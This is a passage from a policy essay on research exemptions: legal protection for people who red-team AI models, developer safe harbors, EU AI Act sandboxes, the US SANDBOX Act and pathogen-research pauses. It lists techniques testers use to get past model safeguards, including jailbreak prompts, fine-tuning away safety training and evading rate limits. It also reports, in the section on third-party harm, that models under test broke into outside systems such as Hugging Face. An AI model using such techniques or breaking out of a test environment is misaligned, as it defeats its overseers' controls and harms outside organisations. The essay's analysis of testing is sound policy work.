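Anthropic has also begun to develop drugs itself. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that the company had built a wet lab, where scientists handle real biological materials. In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) announced the company's own drug discovery programs, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. It also named six research partners: Bristol Myers Squibb, BigHat Biosciences, Divergence Labs, Enveda, Generate Biomedicines and The Column Group. Partners get the attention of Anthropic's scientists, although a research partnership is not the same as a place in the verification program.

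Anthropic now has a commercial reason to delay admitting competitors, as it does with its code scanner, Claude Security. There is no public evidence that it has rejected a drug developer for that reason, and its focus on rare diseases leaves it with few direct competitors for now. The government's role in the program could offer some protection if officials see the applications Anthropic rejects as well as those it accepts.

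## Legal protection for people who test AI systems

Outside testers look for faults in AI models already on the market, such as biased answers or safeguards that a clever prompt can defeat. Their findings may embarrass the developer, help its competitors or become evidence in a lawsuit, yet the developer usually decides whether they can keep their accounts. This puts them in a more awkward position than a drug company applying for access to a biology model, because the drug company and the developer both gain if the company gets access.

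### Why an outside tester may need protection

The most immediate obstacle for testers is the large developers' terms of service. To find out whether a model will produce hate speech or malware, a tester has to try to make it do so, and the terms forbid that. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public interest research. The paper withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. A ban can also stop a researcher's other projects if those projects need the same account. In a talk with the same title, Longpre mentioned the worry that testers who upset a company may hurt their chances of working there.

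Some testers also fear the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits against people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they were given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that users exceed their access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put something off limits, so it is uncertain whether a tester who only breaks the terms of service violates the CFAA.

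In 2022 the Justice Department announced it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. To qualify, a tester must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and must use the findings mainly to promote security or safety. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also may not cover a study of racial bias, because such bias isn't obviously a security flaw.

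Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Willful violations for commercial advantage can be crimes, so a firm that sells testing faces more risk than a university. Export rules on intrusion software can also affect testers who send exploits abroad.

Account bans seem to be a much more common problem than lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues don't cite any case of an AI developer suing a safety researcher. The closest example they mention is OpenAI's argument, in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking.

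### The security research exemption

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 to protect copyrighted works from digital piracy. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from its ban on circumventing access controls, on the advice of the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not harm lawful uses over the next three years, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021).

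In 2015 the Librarian of Congress exempted good-faith security research on certain products, including consumer devices, cars, voting machines and some medical devices. The 2018 rule removed the list of products. The 2021 rule removed a condition that the research violate no other law, though researchers can still face penalties under any other law they break.

The exemption covers only testers who lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer. Someone who tests a chatbot on the developer's servers against the developer's wishes meets neither condition.

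### The 2024 ruling on AI research

In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. Supporters asked the office to extend it to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover other harmful outputs. These supporters included a group of academics, the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for such research, and HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to report flaws. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research. Opponents included an association of app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The licensing bodies feared that the exemption would extend to any disc player with AI in it.

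The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) called the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption. It reasoned that an exemption wouldn't have helped because the researchers' problems came from the developers' control of their own platforms, and researchers with an exemption could still lose their accounts. It also concluded that most of the techniques the researchers described didn't violate section 1201.

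| Technique | The Copyright Office's view |
|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | Not circumvention, because the tester logs in with valid credentials |
| Spacing out requests to stay under a rate limit | Closer to obeying the limit than to evading it |
| Switching internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | Probably not circumvention, though the evidence was thin |
| Jailbreak prompts, which talk a model past its safeguards | Probably not circumvention, because the system processes them like any other prompt |
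| Fine-tuning a model until its safety training weakens | Probably not covered, partly because harmless fine-tuning can do the same by accident |
| Breaking into the login system | Could violate section 1201 and other laws |

The supporters' evidence of harm was weak. They cited a study that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because Ernie suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. They also cited the artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned after he showed that it could reproduce copyrighted images. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project. Section 1201 did not cause the problem in either case, and nobody named a project that a researcher had abandoned because of it. The office added that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

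The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the office on these exemptions, disagreed about one technique. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions was circumvention, and it supported an exemption that wouldn't require the platform's permission. The office had "significant reservations" about dropping that requirement. Running a large model is expensive, and high-volume unauthorized testing could make it harder for a company to offer free or cheap services.

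In an analysis published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Hacking Policy Council called the Copyright Office's reasoning "actually good news". If a developer threatens a tester over jailbreak prompts, the tester can now cite that reasoning. A court could still disagree, however, and the office noted that it wasn't approving the conduct. The council also warned that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal, and that the CFAA could still apply.

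Security research has an exemption and bias research doesn't, which gives researchers a reason to describe a biased answer as a security flaw. The telecommunications agency suggested reading the existing exemption this way, at least in part, but the Copyright Office declined. The label wouldn't necessarily be dishonest, because the same jailbreak may produce both hate speech and malware.

### The next round

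In 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office encouraged AI researchers to take part in the next round of exemption requests if they could show that section 1201 was holding them back. That round has now begun. The office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that on October 28 the office proposed ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions for public comment. Supporters had until December 7 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The office's summary describes the subjects of only a few classes, such as repair, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption.

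The existing exemption for security research is more likely to survive. *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) includes it, and the office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider. Renewed exemptions would last until October 2030.

Applying for exemptions takes a lot of work, even when the activity is lawful. *Unbalanced Interests* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that public interest groups put in thousands of hours and wrote thousands of pages in the 2023–2024 round. A trade association can divide that work among its members more easily than a small research group can.

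### Two kinds of safe harbor

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy that didn't depend on the Copyright Office. They asked developers to promise two kinds of safe harbor to anyone doing good-faith research.

The legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue. The developer would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. In return, testers would stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone could rely on the promise without applying first, but a tester who ended up in court would have to show that their conduct met the conditions.

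The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, because a promise not to sue is little help to someone who can no longer use the model. A developer could let universities or nonprofits vet researchers, with each organization answering for misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data. A developer that didn't want to delegate vetting could instead offer a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

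"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" surveyed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere and found large gaps in their protections for testers. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement actions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith.

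Several of these companies ran researcher access programs, some with free credits. Longpre and colleagues thought these were worthwhile but no substitute for independent access. The company chooses whom to admit, often doesn't tell applicants they were rejected, and can favor researchers who share its values. Longpre and colleagues also reported a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programs. They based this allegation on informal conversations among themselves and other colleagues, and acknowledged that their sample left out people who had been deterred from doing such research at all. Still, a company has little reason to invite its harshest critics.

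### Levels of access

A safe harbor makes it safer for testers to use the access they already have, but it doesn't give them more. Many tests require more access than a chat window provides.

| Level of access | What it lets a tester do |
|---|---|
| Public product | See what users see, though often without knowing whether a filter or the model itself blocked an answer |
| API | Run thousands of prompts automatically |
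| Fixed version of the model | Repeat an experiment without the developer changing the model halfway through |
| Probabilities behind each word | See how close the model came to giving a different answer |
| Model before and after safety training | Measure what the training changed |
| Downloadable weights | Test on the researcher's own computers, with no account to lose |

Longpre and colleagues found that much outside testing concentrated on Meta's Llama models because researchers could download them. Meta's models therefore probably got more scrutiny than a closed model with the same faults would have. A closed developer avoids some bad publicity this way, but it also misses free help in finding flaws.

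Deeper access creates commercial risks for the developer. For example, seeing the probabilities a model assigns to each word makes it easier to train a copy of the model. The developer therefore has a legitimate reason to vet testers before giving them this access, but vetting also gives it another opportunity to choose friendly ones. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence even in METR's study of its research.

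### What companies have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, although its exact scope remained unclear. In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. IBM (2025) published a safe harbor policy the same month, but it covers only research into security flaws.

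HackerOne (2026) announced the most ambitious attempt at a common standard, its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on January 20, 2026. Companies that use HackerOne to receive reports of flaws can adopt it for their own programs. It covers safety bypasses, unintended outputs and other problems that an ordinary security policy may leave out. According to HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, new programs get the older safe harbor for security research by default but must opt in to the AI version. Once a company has opted in, only HackerOne staff can switch it off.

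There doesn't seem to be a public list of companies that have adopted the AI version of the safe harbor. The guide names the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors and others as organizations with safe harbors, but doesn't identify them as adopters of the AI version. Each adopter's HackerOne page shows a badge, so a tester can check programs one at a time. Without a list, it is hard to tell whether the framework has changed much at the companies whose models matter most.

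HackerOne has a commercial interest in the framework because more protected testing means more business for its platform. Other firms could profit too. In MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, the analyst Rob Enderle suggested that security companies could sell AI red-teaming and certify systems they had tested under the framework. These rewards would mostly be fair, though a certificate could mislead customers if the test behind it was superficial.

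### How a developer can game a safe harbor

The simplest way for a developer to game a safe harbor is to keep the right to decide what counts as good faith. It can then welcome a tester who finds a minor bug and withdraw protection from one who finds something embarrassing. Under HackerOne's terms, the developer can't decide the question alone or remove protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common research practices. However, HackerOne's guide doesn't mention an independent referee, so a tester without a lawyer may still give in.

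A developer can also narrow the scope of its program. Adopting HackerOne's safe harbor doesn't change which systems the program covers, so the developer could display the badge while leaving out its main model. Customers and testers would need to check the scope as well as the badge.

Protection also depends on how harm is defined. The Justice Department requires research to be designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. IBM's policy also covers harm to IBM. The natural reading is that testers mustn't damage IBM's systems, which is fair, but a company with similar wording could argue that bad publicity is harm too. Longpre and colleagues would prevent this by having developers promise not to limit research because it "may be against the interests of our company".

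A developer can also use confidentiality to delay the publication of damaging findings. The usual 90-day delay suits software flaws, but developers now release new models so often that a finding may be out of date before it is published. If a tester had reported a flaw in Claude Fable 5 on July 10, 2026, a 90-day delay would have kept it secret until October 8, by which time Fable 5.1 was out. Safety is a weaker reason to delay a finding of bias, because publishing it seldom gives an attacker anything to exploit. A fixed limit at least prevents a developer from extending the delay until the public loses interest.

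The suspensions and the sole-discretion clauses are documented, but none of this evidence shows that developers have adopted safe harbors to control testers. A company could have written such clauses simply because its lawyers were cautious.

### How a rival can misuse one

A competitor could call its copying "research". Suppose a rival sends a model five million prompts, trains its own model on the answers, and publishes a four-page paper about bias. This doesn't meet the Justice Department's definition, because the rival didn't access the model solely for testing and used the results mainly to build a product. The template terms from Longpre and colleagues would also leave the developer's ban on such training in place, because they waive restrictions only for the research itself.

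A rival that does real tests and benefits from them is harder to classify. It might find a jailbreak in a competitor's chatbot, report it, and use what it learned to strengthen its own safeguards. HackerOne's definition seems to allow this, since the findings need only promote the security or safety of the "class" of services the tested system belongs to, and the rival's own chatbot is in that class. This is a good result because the competitor learns about its flaw and customers of both companies are safer.

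A tester who saves a flaw for a sales presentation instead of promptly reporting it to the developer can reveal a competitive motive. HackerOne's protection excludes research done for extortion. But a rival could follow every rule and still test only its competitors' products, so its findings might be accurate but unfair as a comparison. The best remedy is probably to require rivals to disclose their interest, because excluding them would lose some of the people best able to find flaws.

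The Copyright Office's ruling helps rivals as much as academics, because its view of jailbreak prompts doesn't depend on who writes them or why. A developer has to rely mainly on its contract and on closing accounts to stop a competitor that uses valid accounts. It therefore has a legitimate reason to keep those powers, even though they worry independent testers. An appeals process lets the developer use them against a rival that copies its system while giving honest researchers a way to regain access.

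### Harm to third parties

Tests can also hurt organizations that never agreed to take part. In several cases in 2026, models under test broke into outside systems, including a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

A developer's safe harbor binds only the developer, so in such a case the victim can still sue and prosecutors can still bring charges. GitHub, which hosts software projects, tries to reduce this risk in its own program. If a researcher's report concerns another company, GitHub passes on the details only after that company commits not to take legal action against the researcher. This protects the researcher, but a company that refuses to commit may not learn about a flaw that puts its customers at risk.

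The usual definitions of good faith depend on how the tester designed the test, not on whether anything went wrong. A tester who carefully isolated a model could still have acted in good faith even if the model escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. A tester who never checked whether the test machine was connected to the internet would have a much weaker claim to good faith. This is a reasonable way to decide whom to punish, because no precaution works every time.

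Exempting testers from liability is a poor way to decide who pays for the damage their tests cause. Suppose that isolating a test properly costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million break-in from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Isolation then prevents an expected loss of $150,000, so a tester who must pay for any damage will buy it. A tester exempt from paying saves $50,000 by skipping it, and outsiders bear the extra risk. If only some laboratories had such an exemption, they could test more cheaply than their competitors.

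Full liability would fall hardest on small independent testers, much as OpenAI's indemnity clause for biology research falls hardest on start-ups. Insurance might help, or a developer could agree to cover damage caused by outside testers who followed the developer's rules. Longpre and colleagues describe their proposal as "indemnifying" public interest research, but under their model terms, if a third party sues a tester, the developer would only have to make it known that the tester acted in good faith, not pay the claim.

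Exempting testers from prosecution would be easier to defend than exempting them from paying damages. The exemption could cover testers who isolate their systems, stop as soon as they notice a break-in and tell the victim immediately, and the victim could still recover its losses. A developer testing its own model should get no more protection than other testers, since it controls the setup and profits from the model.

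## Research exemptions and regulatory sandboxes in AI law

Legislatures let some firms test AI systems under lighter rules than others must follow. The European Union's AI Act exempts scientific research and most pre-release testing, and it protects firms from fines while they follow a regulator's guidance in a sandbox. A US bill, the SANDBOX Act, would suspend federal rules for approved firms. AI sandboxes are too new to show much about who profits from them, so the best evidence comes from a British sandbox for financial technology that opened in 2016.

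### The AI Act's research exemptions

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, postponed those duties but left the research exemptions unchanged. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems with certain sensitive uses, including hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws.

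Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording of two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts an AI system or model built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, so a finished tool can stay exempt for as long as scientists use it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, including work on a product that a company means to sell.

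Recital 25, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, gives innovation and the freedom of science as reasons for the research exemption. Safety is another reason, because developers find faults by testing and would test less if every prototype had to meet the full law first. A prototype that stays in the laboratory also puts few outsiders at risk. Accordingly, the exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

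Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts only systems whose "sole purpose" is research, but it doesn't require the research to be noncommercial. A company that sells an AI tool only to laboratories could argue that the whole product is exempt. A general chatbot wouldn't qualify just because chemists use it, since the recital on this exemption says that any other system researchers use stays covered. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell a "research edition" and ask few questions about how customers use it. The exemption is worth little unless the product would otherwise face costly duties, and many research tools would not.

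Regulators would probably judge a tool's purpose partly from the vendor's documents. Elsewhere, the Act defines a system's intended purpose by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vendor can write these to suit the exemption, but it also has to attract customers. A brochure that promises faster hiring is good evidence that the tool isn't solely for research.

A developer's use of its own unreleased model raises a similar problem. Under the Act, "putting into service" includes a provider's own use of a system in the EU for its intended purpose. Article 2(8) may therefore no longer protect a company whose engineers in Paris use an unreleased model to write commercial software. The company would have to show that the model existed solely for research, which gives it a reason to describe ordinary product work as research.

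### A product kept in "research preview"

Suppose a firm finishes a tool for ranking job applicants in January 2028, a month after the duties for high-risk systems begin. Complying would take eight months. Instead, the firm gives the tool to 40 employers for free, calls it a "research preview" and uses their feedback to improve it. The employers use its rankings to decide whom to interview.

The label probably wouldn't exempt the tool. The Act counts supplying a system in the course of a commercial activity as making it available on the market, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The firm could say it is collecting research data and not yet doing business, but that is hard to believe if it plans to sell the tool to the same employers. Even if regulators accepted this, supplying a system directly to its first users can count as putting it into service, even without a commercial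 activity. Article 2(8) doesn't cover the employers' testing on real applicants, and Article 2(6) doesn't apply because they are using the tool to hire people.

The firm could still profit from the label if regulators are slow to notice. Say the preview wins it €600,000 in contracts that would otherwise have gone to rivals that waited, and the fine would be €2 million. If regulators catch one such firm in ten, the expected fine is €200,000, which is less than the contracts are worth. The label stops being profitable if they catch one in two, because the expected fine rises to €1 million.

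The firm can lawfully test its tool by ranking past applicants whose results it already knows, which doesn't affect anyone's chances, provided it obeys data protection law. It can also test the tool with real employers under Article 60, after sending a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. Applicants must give informed consent, and the employers must be able to disregard or reverse the tool's recommendations. An honest firm might therefore wait one month rather than eight to begin a real-world test, so it has little excuse for relying on a label.

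Just before the deadline, firms have the opposite incentive. The July regulation lets a provider keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if it lawfully released at least one unit before those duties began and doesn't significantly change the design. In November 2027, the same firm would gain by insisting that its free preview was a market release, while a firm launching an identical preview two months later would gain by insisting that it was research. A regulator could catch some of this by comparing what a firm wrote about its product before and after the deadline.

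### Sandboxes under the AI Act

Each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2, 2027, a year later than the original deadline, though countries may share one. The European Commission's AI Office may also run a sandbox for systems it supervises. A participant agrees on a plan with the authority, develops or tests its system with the authority's guidance, and receives a report on the results when it leaves.

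| What the participant gets | Main conditions | How it could gain on a rival outside |
|---|---|---|
| No fines under the AI Act | Follow the plan and terms, and follow the authority's guidance in good faith | The rival has to interpret the law alone and may be fined for a mistake |
| A report that other authorities must take "positively into account" | Complete the work in the sandbox | Its product may pass its legal checks sooner |
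| Reuse of personal data collected for other purposes | Work on a public-interest project, for example in health or transport, with the data kept isolated and later deleted | It can train a system on data that the rival may not use |

The protection from fines in Article 57(12) has a sound safety purpose. A participant that doesn't fear a fine has less reason to hide a fault from the regulator and can ask how to fix it. It still has to pay for any damage its experiment does to others, so it has a reason to be careful. The authority can also stop a test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

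Good faith should be easier to judge here than under the safe harbors for outside testers, because the regulator can compare what the firm did with a written plan. A firm could still get lenient guidance by leaving out awkward facts. That firm shouldn't be protected, and the words "good faith" probably exclude it, but the regulator would first have to discover the omission.

The access to personal data that Article 59 allows may be worth more than the protection from fines. A start-up that detects disease from scans might get to use thousands of hospital records that a competitor can't. It may use them only if anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't do. It must delete the records when it leaves the sandbox, but Article 59 doesn't require it to delete the model it trained on them. Its advantage can therefore carry over after the sandbox, though part of the reason for allowing the project is to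 get a working system that helps patients.

Any provider that meets the criteria can join a sandbox, and the criteria must be transparent and fair. Authorities have three months to decide on an application. Small firms get priority and enter free, apart from exceptional costs. This puts an outsider in a much better position than waiting for an invitation to Glasswing. CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* reports that the draft rules would admit only systems that are not yet on the market or are undergoing significant modification. A firm with a product already on sale might redesign it just to qualify. The draft also says that the final report does not declare that the product complies with the Act, which should limit the report's use as a seal of approval.

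Firms might also deliberately choose less strict national sandboxes, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The Act could make this more rewarding, because participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effect throughout the EU. The Commission is supposed to adopt common rules to prevent large differences between sandboxes, but it had not done so by April 2026. Firms' choices will be hard to interpret, since a company may choose its own country's sandbox because the regulator speaks its language.

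### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) in September 2025. As of February 2026 it had not become law, according to its entry in the AI legislation database AGORA, *SANDBOX Act* (2025). The bill would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal agency rules that hinder an AI product. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* describes the aim as freeing developers from "outdated or inflexible federal rules".

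The office would send each application to the agencies responsible for the rules. An agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the office would presume it had no objection. If the agency refused, the applicant could appeal to the director of the White House office, who could approve the waiver anyway. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times for two years each, so a company could operate without a rule for ten years while its competitors obeyed it.

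This is only loosely a safety exemption. The bill's stated purposes are AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation. Safety is a condition, since agencies would have to weigh the benefits against risks to health, property and fair dealing. But the benefits can be purely private, because an applicant could satisfy that part of the form by describing how the product would "enhance the operational efficiency" of its own business. A company wouldn't need to pretend to do safety work to qualify, so fewer would, but there would also be less assurance that the public gets something in return.

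The bill has substantial safeguards. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue, and companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. Unlike Executive Order 14409, which has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, the bill would require published criteria for assessing risk and let courts review agency decisions. But agencies wouldn't have to weigh the risk of harm to competitors.

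Silent approval is the weakest part of the bill for safety. It would stop an agency from blocking a useful product by ignoring the application, but an agency with too few engineers could also lose the chance to reject a dangerous one. A company might even benefit from sending a long, complicated application to an agency it knew was overloaded. The EU's 30-day rule for real-world tests has a similar weakness, but it covers tests before release, whereas a waiver under the US bill could last for years.

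### Evidence from the UK's financial sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, admits companies to its sandbox in groups. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Giulio Cornelli and other economists from the Bank for International Settlements, compares how much money firms raised before and after entering. Firms were more likely to raise money after entry, and the average amount rose by about 15 percent.

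Comparing each firm with itself controls for lasting differences between firms, such as the quality of their founders. It can't fully rule out that firms entered just as they were about to raise money anyway. This is plausible because the regulator requires a product to be ready for testing, and start-ups at that stage are often looking for investors.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tested for selection more directly. They studied firms that entered the sandbox between 2016 and 2019, and randomly matched each with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same year and industry. Their fundraising comparison covered 38 sandbox firms and 38 others.

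| Group | Share of firms raising money in an average quarter |
|---|---|
| Matched firms outside the sandbox | 12.8 percent |
| Sandbox firms, whole period | 17.4 percent |
| Sandbox firms before entry | 19.6 percent |
| Sandbox firms after entry | 16.2 percent |

The sandbox firms did better than the matched firms, but they were already doing better before they entered. They also had about twice as many employees on average and didn't grow measurably faster after entry. It seems more likely that the regulator admitted stronger firms, or that stronger firms applied, than that the sandbox made them stronger.

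The sample is too small to show whether entering a sandbox helps firms raise money. After adjusting for industry and date, Hellmann and colleagues estimated that entry lowered a firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter by 1.4 percentage points. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so entry could still have raised that chance by a useful 5 points. They attribute at least part of their disagreement with Cornelli and colleagues to the latter's method, which let the effect of entry vary with a firm's characteristics.

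An exemption gives firms no advantage if the regulator merely picks those that would have succeeded anyway. It does give a firm an advantage if investors trust the firm more because the regulator picked it, even if the relaxed rules themselves are worthless. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, points out that Cornelli and colleagues could not rule out this added trust as the explanation for their result. In interviews by the consulting firm Deloitte, firms said that admission had made them more credible to investors and customers, which supports that explanation.

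Together, the studies make a modest financial advantage plausible but not certain. They offer less evidence on whether the public gained. Allen objects that the research measures benefits to participants, such as funding and patents, not whether consumers were better off or regulation improved. Cornelli and colleagues give a similar caveat about their own results. The findings also may not apply to AI, where a sandbox might admit a company with thousands of employees and a product that millions of people use.

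### Regulatory privilege and open admission

Knight and Mitchell argue in *The Sandbox Paradox* that a sandbox must relax some rules to be useful, but that doing so gives participants a government-granted advantage over similar firms outside it. They worry that this is unfair, distorts competition and encourages favoritism. They don't claim that the harm outweighs the benefits, and they acknowledge that there was little data on whether the harm was occurring.

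The requirement that a product be innovative is a good example of how a sandbox can favor one firm over another. The UK regulator favors products that differ from those already on sale, and Arizona and Utah consider whether comparable products are widely available. A firm that arrives second with an equally good product may therefore have to obey rules that the first firm avoided. The test has some justification, because a regulator with limited staff learns less from a tenth copy of the same product. But it also rewards firms for exaggerating how new their products are, and regulators are not especially good at judging that.

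Regulators can limit the advantage a sandbox gives its first participant by admitting competitors. Australia's original financial sandbox let any firm that met the published conditions start testing once it had notified the regulator. Because no approval was needed, the regulator had little opportunity to choose favorites. Australia added a formal innovation test in 2020, which returned some discretion to the regulator. In Utah, a competitor's presence in the sandbox counts in favor of a new applicant. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau let applicants with similar products base their requests on public information about the first product.

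Open admission to a sandbox makes testing less safe, since a regulator can supervise ten experiments more closely than a thousand. It works best where each test is small and the possible harm is limited. For a system that could injure many people, it may be better to admit a few firms and reduce their advantage by publishing what the regulator learns.

Hellmann and colleagues found some evidence that lessons from the UK sandbox spread to firms outside it. When a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more firms outside the sandbox raised money after a year. They suggest that competitors imitate arrangements that a regulator has already accepted. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in the UK agreed with the regulator that investors could certify themselves after short online tutorials and quizzes. Later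 platforms could expect it to accept the same method. The timing fits this explanation, but the pattern could also arise because growing industries attract both sandbox applicants and other start-ups.

The EU's rules would spread only some sandbox lessons. National authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, on what they have learned from their sandboxes. But the detailed report on a participant becomes public only if both the participant and the authority agree. A firm that has learned how to satisfy the regulator cheaply has little reason to share this with its competitors. Some confidentiality is necessary because firms would otherwise withhold their designs and failures from the regulator. An authority could still publish its interpretation of the law without describing the product that prompted the question.

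The US bill would require more disclosure. A company would have to describe its participation publicly before offering its product to consumers, and the government would report every waiver holder's name to Congress each year. Holders would also report the benefits of their waivers, including any financial ones. These figures would be self-reported, but they would be some of the first direct evidence of what an AI exemption is worth. The White House office would also recommend rules for Congress to amend or repeal. Those changes could extend the relief to everyone, which would end the waiver holders' privilege but also remove whatever protection the rule had given the public.

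Even with this publicity, a competitor would start well behind. A waiver that a company requested would cover only that company, while one that the White House office requested would be open to any company that met its terms. A rival that learned of a company's waiver on launch day and applied immediately could wait 149 days, or almost five months: 14 days for the office to forward its application, 90 for the agency's decision and 45 for a written agreement. If the first company earned $3 million a month from its head start, as the fictitious firm in the first section did, the delay would be worth nearly $15 million to it.

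## Exemptions in the oversight of dangerous pathogen research

Gain-of-function research changes a virus or other organism to give it a new ability or improve an existing one. The disputed experiments make a germ more contagious or more harmful, usually to learn whether it could evolve that way in nature and which vaccines or drugs people would then need.

The US government has restricted such experiments since 2014, mainly by refusing to pay for them, and it has always let some go ahead. This record is longer than any AI sandbox's, and it includes letters in which a research group and its funder worked out whether a restriction applied. Most AI exemptions lack this kind of evidence.

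### The 2014 funding pause

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, set out the scope in its notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause covered work that scientists could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. Studies of naturally occurring viruses could continue unless they were likely to have the same effect.

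The pause also did not cover computer modeling or experiments on isolated genes (U.S. Government, 2014). The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security".

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and asked the scientists in charge to assess whether it did. According to figures from NIH's director in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, the final count was 21, and 10 of those projects later received exceptions. All 10 were on flu or MERS, and they restarted under an exemption meant for urgent cases.

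There was a good case for some of the exceptions. MERS was infecting people at the time, and researchers had no small animal in which to test treatments. Adapting the virus to mice is one way to get such an animal, but it can make the virus more harmful to mammals. In KBIA (2014), the MERS researcher Matthew Frieman called it "potentially the worst time" for a pause. The flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry reported that NIH had ordered her to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses. Officials said in answers published the next month that such surveillance should generally continue.

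The government expected to need 12 months to write a new policy, but the pause lasted 38 months, until December 2017. Large NIH grants seldom run for more than five years, so a scientist who got an early exception could have published several papers while a competitor waited. Whether this happened is unknown. Finding out would require comparing the later papers and grants of the 10 excepted projects with those of the other 11, and accounting for the different dates of the exceptions.

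### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with partners including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The letters about this grant concern how the pause worked and don't settle the separate dispute over where COVID-19 came from.

In a May 2016 progress report, EcoHealth disclosed that its Chinese partners had built chimeras, viruses assembled from parts of others, that resembled the SARS virus. It proposed to test whether these viruses could infect animals and human cells, and to build more chimeras from the MERS virus. NIH managers sent the plan to an internal committee that judged which studies the pause covered, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the research. The group describes the committee's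 vetting as informal.

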